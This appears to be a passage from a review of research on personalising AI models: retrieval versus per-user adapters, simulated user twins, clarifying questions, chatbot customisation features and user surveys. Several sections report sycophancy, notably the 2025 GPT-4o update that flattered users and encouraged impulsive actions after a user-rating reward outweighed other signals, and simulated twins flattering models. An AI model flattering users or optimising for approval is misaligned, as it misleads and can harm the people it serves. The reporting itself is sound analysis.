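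Salemi and Zamani (2025) used LaMP to compare prompting and training directly in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning …*. For prompting, they retrieved four items from the person's history and put them in the prompt. For training, they trained a separate adapter on each person's data alone, so that no one's information could reach anyone else. The base model was FlanT5-XXL, an older open model with 11 billion parameters. The experiment required 37,560 adapters and more than 10,000 hours of computation on high-end graphics processors.

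Retrieval improved results over the unpersonalised model by an average of 14.92 per cent, adapters by 1.07 per cent, and the two together by 15.98 per cent. The table shows the best adapter setting and the best retrieval system overall, which picks a search technique for each request. Word overlap measures how many words the output shares with the recorded text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Measure | Neither | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
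|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers an author cited | Accuracy | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Tag for a film | Accuracy | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Stars in a product review | Average error (lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| News headline | Word overlap | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Title of a research paper | Word overlap | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.481 |
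| Email subject | Word overlap | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Paraphrase of a tweet | Word overlap | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

The benefit of retrieval varies widely. Retrieval raised accuracy on citations by a third but barely changed results on paper titles. The retrieval system matters too, since plain keyword search raised the email score to 0.412 but slightly lowered the tweet score.

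The citation task was also unfair to adapters. The histories contained no examples of citation choices, so Salemi and Zamani trained each adapter to write an abstract from a title, which is poor preparation for guessing what somebody cited. On the other tasks, adapters mostly had too little data, with histories averaging from 16 items for tweets to 205 for news. Adapters were more likely to help people with long histories, while retrieval was less likely to, perhaps because the right items are harder to find in a long history. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) likewise cites earlier findings that fine-tuning helps more for people with longer histories, and that combining it with retrieval improves results further.

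Adapters can do better if they also draw on other people's data, which Salemi and Zamani ruled out for privacy. Profile-to-PEFT, by Tan, Zhang and colleagues, learns from a large population how profiles relate to behaviour, and produces an adapter directly from a user's profile. They compared it with several kinds of prompt and with OPPU, which trains an adapter for each person. They ran the tests with Qwen2.5-7B on LaMP and a related benchmark with longer texts. "Unusual users" in the table are people whose profiles differed most from those in the training data.

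| Method | Accuracy, random users, per cent | Accuracy, unusual users, per cent | Word overlap, random users | Word overlap, unusual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 50.5 | 53.2 | 0.287 | 0.294 |
| Two retrieved items in the prompt | 50.7 | 53.4 | 0.301 | 0.319 |
| Written summary in the prompt | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.312 | 0.329 |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5 | 57.5 | 0.310 | 0.334 |
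| One adapter shared by everybody | 52.2 | 53.6 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| OPPU | 56.8 | 52.8 | 0.301 | 0.305 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 58.0 | 58.1 | 0.322 | 0.326 |

Profile-to-PEFT has the highest accuracy, but its lead over putting the user's full history in the prompt is about half a percentage point, which is too small to be reliable with around 200 test users per task. For unusual users, the full history gave slightly better texts. Profile-to-PEFT has a clearer advantage in speed, averaging 40 milliseconds per request compared with 462 for the full history. Personal information did help here, since both methods beat an adapter trained for the task on everybody's data without identifying individual users.

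In these benchmarks, retrieval, summaries and adapters all start from the same recorded history, and no users had to describe themselves. The benchmarks therefore compare only ways of storing and applying that history. On that narrower question, text in the prompt is at least competitive with personal weights, even though the models had no special training in using such text.

### Writing like someone and writing for them

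A high score on LaMP means that the model can imitate a person, but an adapter that could draft Nadia's emails wouldn't necessarily write the answers she likes to read. A journalist might prefer a model's headline to the one that ran, but a word-overlap measure would score it poorly if it used different words. The recorded text also isn't always the person's own work. Salemi and Zamani found that adapters sometimes did worse for researchers with many papers, and checked 18 such cases. In 17 of them, the researcher wasn't the main author of most of the papers in the history, so the adapter had learned to write like their co-authors.

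Measures of imitation and measures of preference can give different results in the same experiment. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) combined personal adapters with a method for learning from a few examples. Word overlap rose consistently, but results were mixed on measures meant to reflect preference.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure preference more directly by having GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 5 for how well they suited a user's profile. On Reddit posts by random users, the Profile-to-PEFT adapter scored highest, averaging 2.21, compared with 1.77 for a prompt containing the profile and 1.71 for the unpersonalised model. All three scores are low, and, as with any simulated judge, the ratings matter only if they resemble those the person in the profile would give.

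### Simulated twins of real participants

Kirk and colleagues could check that resemblance because they repeated PRISM-X with a simulated twin of each participant. GPT-4o read the person's demographic facts, statement about AI behaviour and description of their values, and played that person. In one version, it read the four conversations the participant had held and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

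Across all participants together, model strengths estimated from the twins' rankings correlated with the human estimates at 0.98 or higher, although only four models were compared. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the models in the same order as people did, but those that read the participants' conversations swapped the top two, placing the pooled model above the personalised one. That ranking was therefore wrong about whether individual feedback adds anything, although the difference between the two models in the human estimates was tiny.

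Agreement with individuals was much weaker. Kirk and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models form six pairs, and

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / 6

If Nadia ranks the models A, B, C, D and her twin ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. For random rankings, tau averages zero, which corresponds to agreement on half the pairs.

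| Compared with the participant's ranking | Tau | Approximate share of pairs in the same order, per cent | Same favourite, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 56 | 32.3 |
| Twin that read the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61 | 40.1 |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79 | 68.8 |

The last row measures people's consistency by comparing each participant's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same round. This sets a high benchmark, since people would probably be less consistent if asked again days later. Even so, a twin given everything the participant had read picked the same favourite only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

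An average can be right even when the individual judgements behind it are poor, because errors that differ from person to person cancel out, while tastes that people and GPT-4o share remain. One shared taste is for longer answers. An extra 100 characters in a conversation's answers raised the odds of ranking a model first by about 15 per cent, with a similar effect for people and twins. A simulated population can therefore show that people prefer longer answers on average without identifying those who prefer short ones.

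The twins also favoured whichever model came first. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so each position should have won about a quarter of the time. For people, the shares ranged from 23 to 29 per cent. Twins reading the participants' conversations ranked the first model best in 33.8 per cent of rounds and the last model best in 15.0 per cent. For twins that held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9 and 7.2 per cent. Showing each pair in both orders, as Shenfeld and colleagues did when collecting simulated choices, reduces this bias. Randomising the order removes the bias from the average but not from individual judgements.

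In conversation, the twins behaved differently from the people they represented. GPT-5.4 scored the messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. For flattery and excessive agreement, the twins averaged 3.4 and the people 1.2. The twins were also more likely to repeat details from their profiles and less likely to write informally. They chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while the people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The twins resembled one another far more than the people did, especially when talking about their emotional wellbeing.

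These differences affect the tested model, whose answers were more specific and more sycophantic with twins than with people. Sycophantic messages from people tended to be followed by slightly more sycophantic answers, while those from twins tended to be followed by less sycophantic ones. A developer who relied on simulated conversations could miss a tendency towards mutual flattery that appears with real users.

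Kirk and colleagues tested a common but basic way of simulating people, and methods that train simulators on human behaviour may do better. Simulations prompted with written demographic descriptions have known weaknesses. In their paper on Aplaud adapters, Li, Jin and colleagues cite a series of studies in which such prompts produced uniform and biased survey answers. The P-RLHF and reward factorisation studies gave their simulated PRISM users richer profiles than this, but Kirk and colleagues' simulated twins had richer profiles too.

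### Why the gains shrink with real people

Three of these experiments compared P-RLHF's training method with pooled training on the same choices or ratings:

| Users | Who judged | Comparisons the personalised model won, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Six artificial profiles | GPT-4 | 91 |
| 20 PRISM participants, simulated | GPT-4o | 62 to 66, counting ties as wins |
| 530 PRISM participants | The participants | 51 |

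The base models and prompts differed, so the judge cannot be the only reason for the decline. Much of it probably comes from how far the users disagree. Suppose people differ on a single trait, a pooled model always gives the majority what it wants, and a personalised model gives everybody what they want. If *m* is the minority's share of users, the personalised model wins every comparison with them and half of those with the majority, where the two models do equally well:

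win rate = *m* + (1 − *m*)/2 = (1 + *m*)/2

With users split evenly, this gives 75 per cent. If the trait is length and 9 per cent of people prefer shorter answers, as Chen estimates for PRISM, it gives 54.5 per cent, even with perfect personalisation. The six artificial profiles allowed even larger gains, because GPT-4 judged each answer only on the trait its profile named, and ordinary answers are often middling on that trait.

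Real people are also less consistent than simulated users. If those in the minority picked the answer that suited them only three times in four, the expected win rate in the length example would fall to about 52 per cent. A rule that always selects the shorter summary never makes this mistake, and a language model told to prefer concise answers makes it relatively rarely. Each simulated choice therefore gives more information about the user than a human choice does, so a method that needs ten choices from a simulated user may need many more from a person.

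Training on feedback has a further advantage when similar language models supply the training choices and judge the test. The trained model learns what such a judge rewards, including preferences that no user shares, while the model prompted with a user description doesn't receive this training.

For the argument about articulation, the design of the simulated users matters even more than their accuracy. When GPT-4o plays a person from a written profile, all its information about that person's tastes is already in words. A prompt containing the same profile would omit none of it, so if a trained model still performs better, the prompted model must have applied the profile less well. Such a test cannot reveal preferences that people have but cannot express, which are the kind that training on feedback is supposed to capture.

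## Experiments in which the model asks the user questions

People who can't write a good description of their tastes may still be able to answer questions about them. To write a description, they have to think of everything that matters, guess what the model would otherwise get wrong, and put it all into sentences. A question supplies the topic, and often a yes or no is enough. Nadia might never think to write that she now cooks for four, but she could say so at once if a chatbot asked how many people were eating. If people answer questions well but write poor descriptions, they may struggle to write or to think of what to mention. However, a question can also lead someone to form a preference they didn't have before.

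### Five minutes of questions or five minutes of writing

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of finding out people's preferences in a study of 388 participants. In its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model writes each new question based on the person's earlier answers. GPT-4 asked the questions, which covered one of three subjects: which online articles the person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each participant used one method for up to five minutes.

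| Method | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| Generated examples | Judged cases that GPT-4 invented, such as an article or an unusual email address |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered questions such as whether they enjoy articles about health |
| Open-ended questions | Answered questions such as what their hobbies are and why they like them |
| Written description | Wrote a short paragraph about their preferences |
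| Existing examples (articles only) | Judged real news articles, picked at random or to cover a range of topics |

Participants then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read each person's earlier writing or answers and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers measured how far and how quickly this score rose above GPT-4's score with no information about the person.

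By the researchers' count, questions did better than written descriptions in six of the ten comparisons on final score, and in seven when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, but the groups were too small to establish the difference on one of them, stealing bread. When the researchers scored only how well GPT-4 ranked the cases, the gains were smaller and less certain.

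On articles, GPT-4's questions also did significantly better than having people accept or reject real headlines. People gave GPT-4 more useful information in five minutes by talking about their interests, which is some evidence against the view that reacting to examples conveys more than words do.

GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information. The difference could be noise, but some participants had described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". An invented example could have exposed the mistake, but the people who wrote descriptions never saw how GPT-4 interpreted them and couldn't revise them.

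Participants rated how mentally demanding their method was on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding, particularly when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

### Whether the questions changed people's minds

A model that questions people could also influence them, which would make its predictions look better than they are. Li, Tamkin and colleagues therefore compared the share of people who said yes to each new case after answering GPT-4's questions with the share after writing a description. The shares were about the same, so they found no sign that the questions had influenced people.

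The check compares groups, so it would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. It would also miss a shift that both exercises caused. The comparison group had just put its preferences into words, and the poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that doing this can change a choice.

The participants differed enough for personal information to be useful. On average, their answers to a test question were about as divided as a 77-to-23 vote. If they had agreed more, GPT-4 could have predicted most answers without asking them anything.

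### Choosing the next question by expected information

GPT-4 chose its questions in that study simply because a prompt told it to ask informative ones. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, instead calculated which question would be most informative. Their system, OPEN, measures uncertainty about a person in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The value of a question is the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty expected after the answer:

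expected gain(*q*) = H(θ) − Σ p(*y* | *q*) × H(θ | *y*, *q*)

Here θ stands for the person's tastes, *q* for the question and *y* for a possible answer. H is the uncertainty, and the sum runs over all possible answers, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a news app assigns equal probability to science, food, politics and sport being Nadia's favourite topic, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The app could ask her to choose between a page of science and food and a page of politics and sport. Either choice leaves two equally likely topics, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 1 bit. The app could instead ask whether science is her favourite. A yes, with probability 1/4, would leave no uncertainty. A no, with probability 3/4, would leave three topics, or 1.58 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits and the expected gain is 0.81 bits, so the first question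 is better.

This assumes that Nadia always chooses according to her tastes. If she does so only three times out of four, the gain from the first question falls from 1 bit to 0.19 bits.

OPEN starts with a list of features from GPT-4. For news, GPT-4 named ten, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. OPEN represents a person's tastes as a weight for each feature and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict their choices. It begins with many hypothetical people whose weights differ, most widely on the features that GPT-4 ranked highest. It then picks the most informative pair of options, each combining two features, and GPT-4 turns the pair into a readable question with two example articles. After each answer, the hypothetical people who would probably have given the same answer count for more.

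Handa and colleagues gave each version of the system to about 40 people, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose one from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The questions that OPEN chose by calculation led to better predictions than paired questions that GPT-4 wrote unaided. But they worked only when put in ordinary language. People who had to interpret the bare list of features gave much less useful answers, and one called the task thoroughly confusing.

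When GPT-4 made the predictions from the transcript, open-ended questions did far better than either kind of paired question. OPEN overtook open-ended questions because its own formula predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. Much of OPEN's advantage therefore came from how it used people's answers, and free answers still seemed to contain more information than answers to paired questions. However, some participants in the free conversations complained of repetition, and one felt that the chatbot ignored their replies "as though it had its own 'agenda'". *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025) later extended information-based questioning to opinion polls and student assessment.

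Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. Handa and colleagues take this as a sign that written specifications, such as prompts, may be less useful than learned weights. But a ranking shows only that someone puts science before politics, not by how much, and OPEN's predictions got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking. Asking people to divide 100 points among the features, as Slovic did with his stockbrokers, would have kept some information about how much each feature mattered. The experiment also had no group that wrote a description, so it can't show how a good description would have compared.

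### One questionnaire for everybody

A simpler design shows every user the same questions with the same possible answers. In Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues' *FaST* (2025), users pick a favourite from three or four responses to each question, and never have to say what they like about it. One of the two questionnaires has 100 general questions, such as what civil engineering is, each with four explanations to choose from.

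GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire in advance and names 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour or technical detail. A small model scores every response on each feature, and the system learns one weight per feature from the user's choices. To fine-tune a language model for that user, the system then generates several responses to each question, ranks them with the learned weights and trains the model on the best.

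When trained on half of the questions, the weights predicted the user's favourite of four new explanations 75 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy stayed about as high with as few as 16 training questions. Because everybody judges the same responses, such a questionnaire could also provide the overlapping judgements that Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorisation needs.

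However, GPT-4o made the choices instead of people. It played eight invented users, who combined three simple tastes: childlike or expert, brief or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. People would be less consistent and would probably need more questions. Even 16 questions with four explanations each would mean reading 64 explanations, and nobody has measured how tiring that is.

Thonet and colleagues also tested written descriptions by giving GPT-4o each invented user's true description. Its answers suited the users better than the fine-tuned models' answers did, scoring 0.80 points above an ordinary answer on a five-point scale, compared with 0.57 for the best version of FaST. GPT-4o is much stronger than the 3-billion-parameter model they trained, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. But it does mean that a questionnaire is most useful to people who couldn't have written those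 three tastes down.

### Whether current models ask

Researchers told the models in GATE to ask questions. Models often don't ask without such an instruction. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models usually answered ambiguous factual questions directly, even though they could recognise the ambiguity. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but still in at most about 5 per cent of cases. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested longer office tasks, in which GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Many of those questions were about the task, such as which quarter's data to use, rather than the user's tastes.

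Models also ask few questions in tests of preferences. When shopping for simulated users in *AcCoRD* (2026), leading models spoke to the user fewer than two times on average, and every model satisfied all of the user's preferences in less than 30 per cent of cases. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to find out how a simulated user liked things explained before answering. The models could take five turns but asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the answer suited the user less well than one written without asking any questions.

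Models that asked more questions tended to do better in that test, but forcing them to ask more made their answers fit the user less well in mathematics and science. The content and order of the questions also matter. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated traveller to Mumbai who avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked broad questions and discovered this preference with its third, while a small Qwen model asked about regional dishes and festivals and found it only with its fifth.

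The strongest recent models choose their questions much better. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in customer service with simulated users who mostly revealed details only when asked. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. In shopping tasks, though, the eight models together uncovered only 31.1 per cent of the requirements users had withheld, even with no limit on questions.

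Developers can also train a model to ask questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions that had made a good final answer more likely. On 72 per cent of tasks, the trained model's answers were preferred to those of the original model. The users were again simulated.

### What questions cost the user

Zhang and colleagues also studied which questions are tiresome. Two professional annotators read pairs of simulated conversations and said which would be more tiring for the user. When both conversations had the same number of questions, they mostly picked the one whose questions were less worth asking, for instance because the user had already given the answer. An AI judge's scores for the questions' value matched the annotators' choices 74 per cent of the time, while question length matched them only 57 per cent of the time, close to chance.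 The annotators did not take part in the conversations, so their choices show how tiring a conversation looks to a reader.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, measured how a model's questions affected the people who answered them. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip, each with some fixed requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences, each with two options and their drawbacks. For example, it asked whether they would rather install a smart lock themselves or have somebody do it. The other half got an answer straight away, with those preferences filled in at random.

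| | Without questions | With two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Seconds spent reading the answer | 81 | 55 |
| Seconds spent evaluating it | 81 | 60 |
| Asked for a change because of a preference, per cent | 19 | 11 |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged, per cent | 61 | 76 |
| Accepted an answer with a planted mistake unchanged, per cent | 39 | 52 |

Participants found the questions useful and rated the extra effort of answering them at only 2.8 out of 7. They also saved about 46 seconds afterwards, but this excludes the time spent answering, so they may not have saved time overall. The researchers selected the best of three candidate questions for each decision, so a product's questions might be more annoying.

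The last row of the table shows that people who had answered questions were more willing to accept an answer containing a planted mistake, even though each mistake broke a requirement they could see on the screen, such as installation within a week. They accepted 60 per cent of these answers when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent when it did not. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt the matter was settled, or that an answer reflecting their own choice looked more carefully prepared. Questions can therefore help users articulate what they want while making them less likely to notice when the assistant fails to apply it.

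### Knowing, remembering or writing

Typing seems to be the smallest part of the burden on users. In Handa and colleagues' experiment, people who only chose between options A and B reported about the same mental demand as people who typed free answers. GATE's participants found yes-or-no questions easier than writing a description, but with those questions they also didn't have to decide what to write about.

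Thinking of what to mention is harder, partly because people don't notice what they have left out. Li, Tamkin and colleagues asked people who wrote descriptions to rate how fully they had covered their preferences, before and after seeing the test cases. On a seven-point scale, the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread. Questions can leave the same gaps. Handa and colleagues found that participants also felt the paired questions GPT-4 wrote unaided were complete until they saw the test, when their ratings dropped significantly. People may feel they have told a system everything only because they haven't yet seen a case it will get wrong.

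People sometimes have no preference until they learn more. For *Beyond expert users* (2026), Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, such as its price, neckline and material. Participants could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten questions directly. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples they had requested, and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. The features they needed help with varied from person to person.

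Saracay and colleagues used this idea to build a shopping test in which simulated users can form some preferences only after getting an example or an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led users to the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had their full preferences from the start, but 27.6 per cent when it had five turns to help them work those preferences out. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions, many of which the simulated users couldn't answer. The simulation's rules guarantee some of the drop in Claude's success rate, but the sweater study suggests that the underlying problem is real.

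Seeing options helps people who don't yet know what they want more than being asked again for a description, which supports one part of the case for comparative feedback. It doesn't show that their choices have to be trained into a model's weights, because most participants could write down what they wanted once they had seen the examples. But the researchers counted any reply that wasn't blank, and didn't check whether people would later choose a sweater that matched it. Participants may have made up some of these preferences on the spot, and a model trained on their choices would have learned those too.

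## Personalisation in products and what users say about it

ChatGPT lets users choose from examples, much as Saracay and colleagues did with sweaters. Users can pick a ready-made personality from a list, and OpenAI publishes each personality's answers to the same questions. On how to spend a rainy day, the Efficient answer is a bare list of activities, while the Friendly one includes details such as warm drinks and heavy socks. Nadia could pick Efficient from these samples without writing that she dislikes small talk.

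### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer

In June 2026, ChatGPT users could choose the default personality or Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. The chosen personality applies to every chat, but not to things the user asks ChatGPT to produce, such as emails or code. Saved memories and custom instructions can override it.

Custom instructions cover preferences that the list leaves out. According to OpenAI's help page on custom instructions, they can be up to 1,500 characters (roughly 250 words) on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 characters (roughly 830 words) on the others. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends them for stable preferences, such as tone and format, and suggests putting the details of a task in the chat itself. Memory adds facts that a user asks ChatGPT to remember and, if the user allows it, context from recent conversations.

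Claude has similar features. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes instructions for the whole account, instructions for a single project, and styles. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) lists the styles as Normal, Learning, Concise, Explanatory and Formal. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* explains that Claude also condenses past chats into a running summary, which users can view and edit. This feature is on by default.

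Clark and colleagues compared the main products in December 2025. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all accepted custom instructions. All four could also draw on past conversations, although Gemini required a paid plan for this. Gemini users can also create "Gems", customised versions of the assistant.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions training separate weights for each user when describing these features. For Gemini, Clark and colleagues list only instructions, stored personal settings and past conversations as sources of personalisation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) add search history in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. Kirk and colleagues write that deployed systems typically personalise by putting information about the user in the system prompt. There is no public sign that any of these three chatbots uses personalised fine-tuning, though the companies could do more than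 they disclose.

OpenAI uses information from custom instructions to improve its models in general, for example by teaching a model to adapt to instructions "without overdoing it". Users can opt out. This training improves how the models apply everyone's instructions, but it doesn't produce a separate model for each user.

### Guided control and unreliable instructions

In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (November 2025), Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, explained why ChatGPT has preset personalities. Simo wrote that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to a large number of settings or open-ended options, while power users want finer control. Most people want a single assistant that adapts to the subject and is direct in some conversations and empathetic in others. A fixed description such as "be direct" would serve them badly in some conversations.

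Simo also acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes kept using em dashes after a user had told it not to, or drifted from the personality a user had defined. The new GPT-5.1 models were supposed to follow custom instructions more reliably over a long conversation.

The post announced a new product and gives no sample sizes, survey questions or results. It is good evidence of how OpenAI understands its users, but other researchers can't check its claims.

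Clark and colleagues tested how well GPT-5 Chat, an earlier model, followed 65 instructions that people had shared on Reddit about how the model should find or present information. For each instruction, a second model, GPT-5 Mini, held conversations with GPT-5 Chat and flagged answers that seemed to break it. GPT-5 Mini flagged at least one conversation for 55 of the 65 instructions. Two human experts then checked the flagged conversations. Both saw a violation in 22.2 per cent of them, and at least one did in 48.1 per cent.

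Some failures involved elaborate instructions, such as one to give short answers to questions in brackets and full answers to all others. In another case, the instruction was to be concise, but GPT-5 Mini then asked for three paragraphs. GPT-5 Chat wrote all three, as many users would want. The experts disagreed about roughly a quarter of the flagged conversations, so it isn't always clear whether an instruction has failed. GPT-5 Mini was also looking for failures, so these figures overstate how often instructions fail in ordinary use.

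### How many people write instructions

There seems to be no published figure for how many people write custom instructions. Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, and asked the ChatGPT users how many memories their accounts held and what their custom instructions said. The paper doesn't report the answers, which wouldn't have measured ordinary use anyway, because the survey invited people with no instructions to write some before continuing.

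*I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how many people customise an AI in a lasting way. Of 1,071 people in the US and UK who had already used conversational AI, 213, or about 20 per cent, said they had done so. This figure includes people who had built a custom GPT, a Gem or a fictional character. At least 16 of the 213 had misunderstood the question, and people who said yes could earn £2.25 for a full survey instead of 10 pence. The share of this group who write custom instructions is therefore probably below 20 per cent, and the group doesn't represent chatbot users in general.

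Even an exact figure for the share of users who write custom instructions would be hard to interpret. A user who has none may be happy with the default, may not know the feature exists, or may have tried to write some and given up, and only in the last case did the user fail to put their preferences into words.

### How pooled feedback changed ChatGPT

Companies don't seem to train a model for each user, but they do train on pooled feedback from many users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Training on user feedback probably contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

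OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

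For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.58 to 0.44. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.56 to 0.52, and training will make flattery more likely, although neither signal has changed.

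OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't separate the effects of the changes, which also included better use of memory. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was common.

The tests before the release had the same weakness as the training. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response.

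This case is a problem for the idea that feedback reveals what people really want. Users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings deliberately, so OpenAI wasn't misreading accidental signals such as typing speed. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simo later similarly distinguished what people say they want in the moment from what they want from AI over time, and compared the danger to being able to edit one's husband so that he always agreed.

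Personalised fine-tuning could limit such damage to the users whose ratings caused it, but the damage would be harder to notice, because OpenAI's staff can try out one model before a release but not a separate model for each of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

The quickest fix was also a change to written text. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the Sunday night, which it said removed much of the harm, and then took about 24 hours to restore the previous model.

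### Which methods people find acceptable

After their blind experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked the 530 participants about six ways a system could learn about them. Participants rated each method for usefulness, comfort and sense of autonomy, and the researchers combined these ratings into an acceptability score from 0 to 100. Methods that rely on stated preferences or ratings averaged 74.2, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer things without asking. Among these, people were least willing to accept the use of physiological responses or psychological traits. They were more positive about chat history, which they considered useful, but felt it gave them less autonomy.

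Kirk and colleagues note that their personalised model learned from ratings, one of the methods people liked. But people also liked stating their preferences, as users do when they write custom instructions. The survey covered where the information comes from, not whether a company stores it as text or as weights, so it gives no reason to prefer training to prompting. It does suggest some unease about memory features that collect facts from past chats by default.

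The participants had also just spent most of an hour rating chatbots for pay. The small number of dislikes in *UXBench* suggests that people can approve of a system that learns from ratings and still not bother to rate anything.

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) asked 109 English-speaking users about a deeper level of control, over the system prompt that the company writes. Of these, 78.9 per cent wanted some influence over the prompt, but few wanted to write it themselves.

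| Preferred form of influence | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Setting preferences without writing a prompt | 20.2 |
| Choosing between presets | 14.7 |
| Automatic adaptation | 13.8 |
| Unrestricted editing | 8.3 |
| No influence | 12.8 |

The remaining participants chose other options, including 8.3 per cent who only wanted to know how the company had designed the prompt. The two most popular choices were just six people apart, out of 109. The preference for guided control still agrees with Simo's account, and the comments help to explain it. One participant had trouble with articulation, writing "I don't always know what to type for a system prompt", and asked for examples. Others worried instead that their changes would make the answers worse or remove safety rules.

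These people were fairly experienced, with 44 per cent using AI at least once a day. A less experienced group might want even more guidance. People who want control also may not use it, and Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that most people never change a product's default settings.

### What happens when people try to customise an assistant

*From Prompting to Partnering* (Thu and Kocaballi, 2025) reports interviews with eight ChatGPT users, seven of whom had used the old GPT-3.5 model for the study's tasks. They described rewording requests several times to get a useful answer, and found it tiring. Most wanted ChatGPT to remember their preferences between conversations so that they wouldn't have to repeat them. Memory and custom instructions now do much of this, so the interviews are mainly of historical interest, but they show that some of the burden people attributed to prompting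 came from having to prompt repeatedly.

People who customise an assistant often don't get it right the first time. In Skjuve and colleagues' final sample of 169 people, most of whom used ChatGPT, about 70 per cent had revised their settings after trying them, and they described a process of trial and error. Advocates of training, by contrast, often assume that a person must get a user description right in one attempt.

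Of these users, 55 per cent did all the customising themselves, while 41 per cent involved the AI. Some asked it to review their instructions or suggest better wording, and one reasoned that "The AI know more about itself than I do". Users can therefore decide what they want and let the model help write the instructions.

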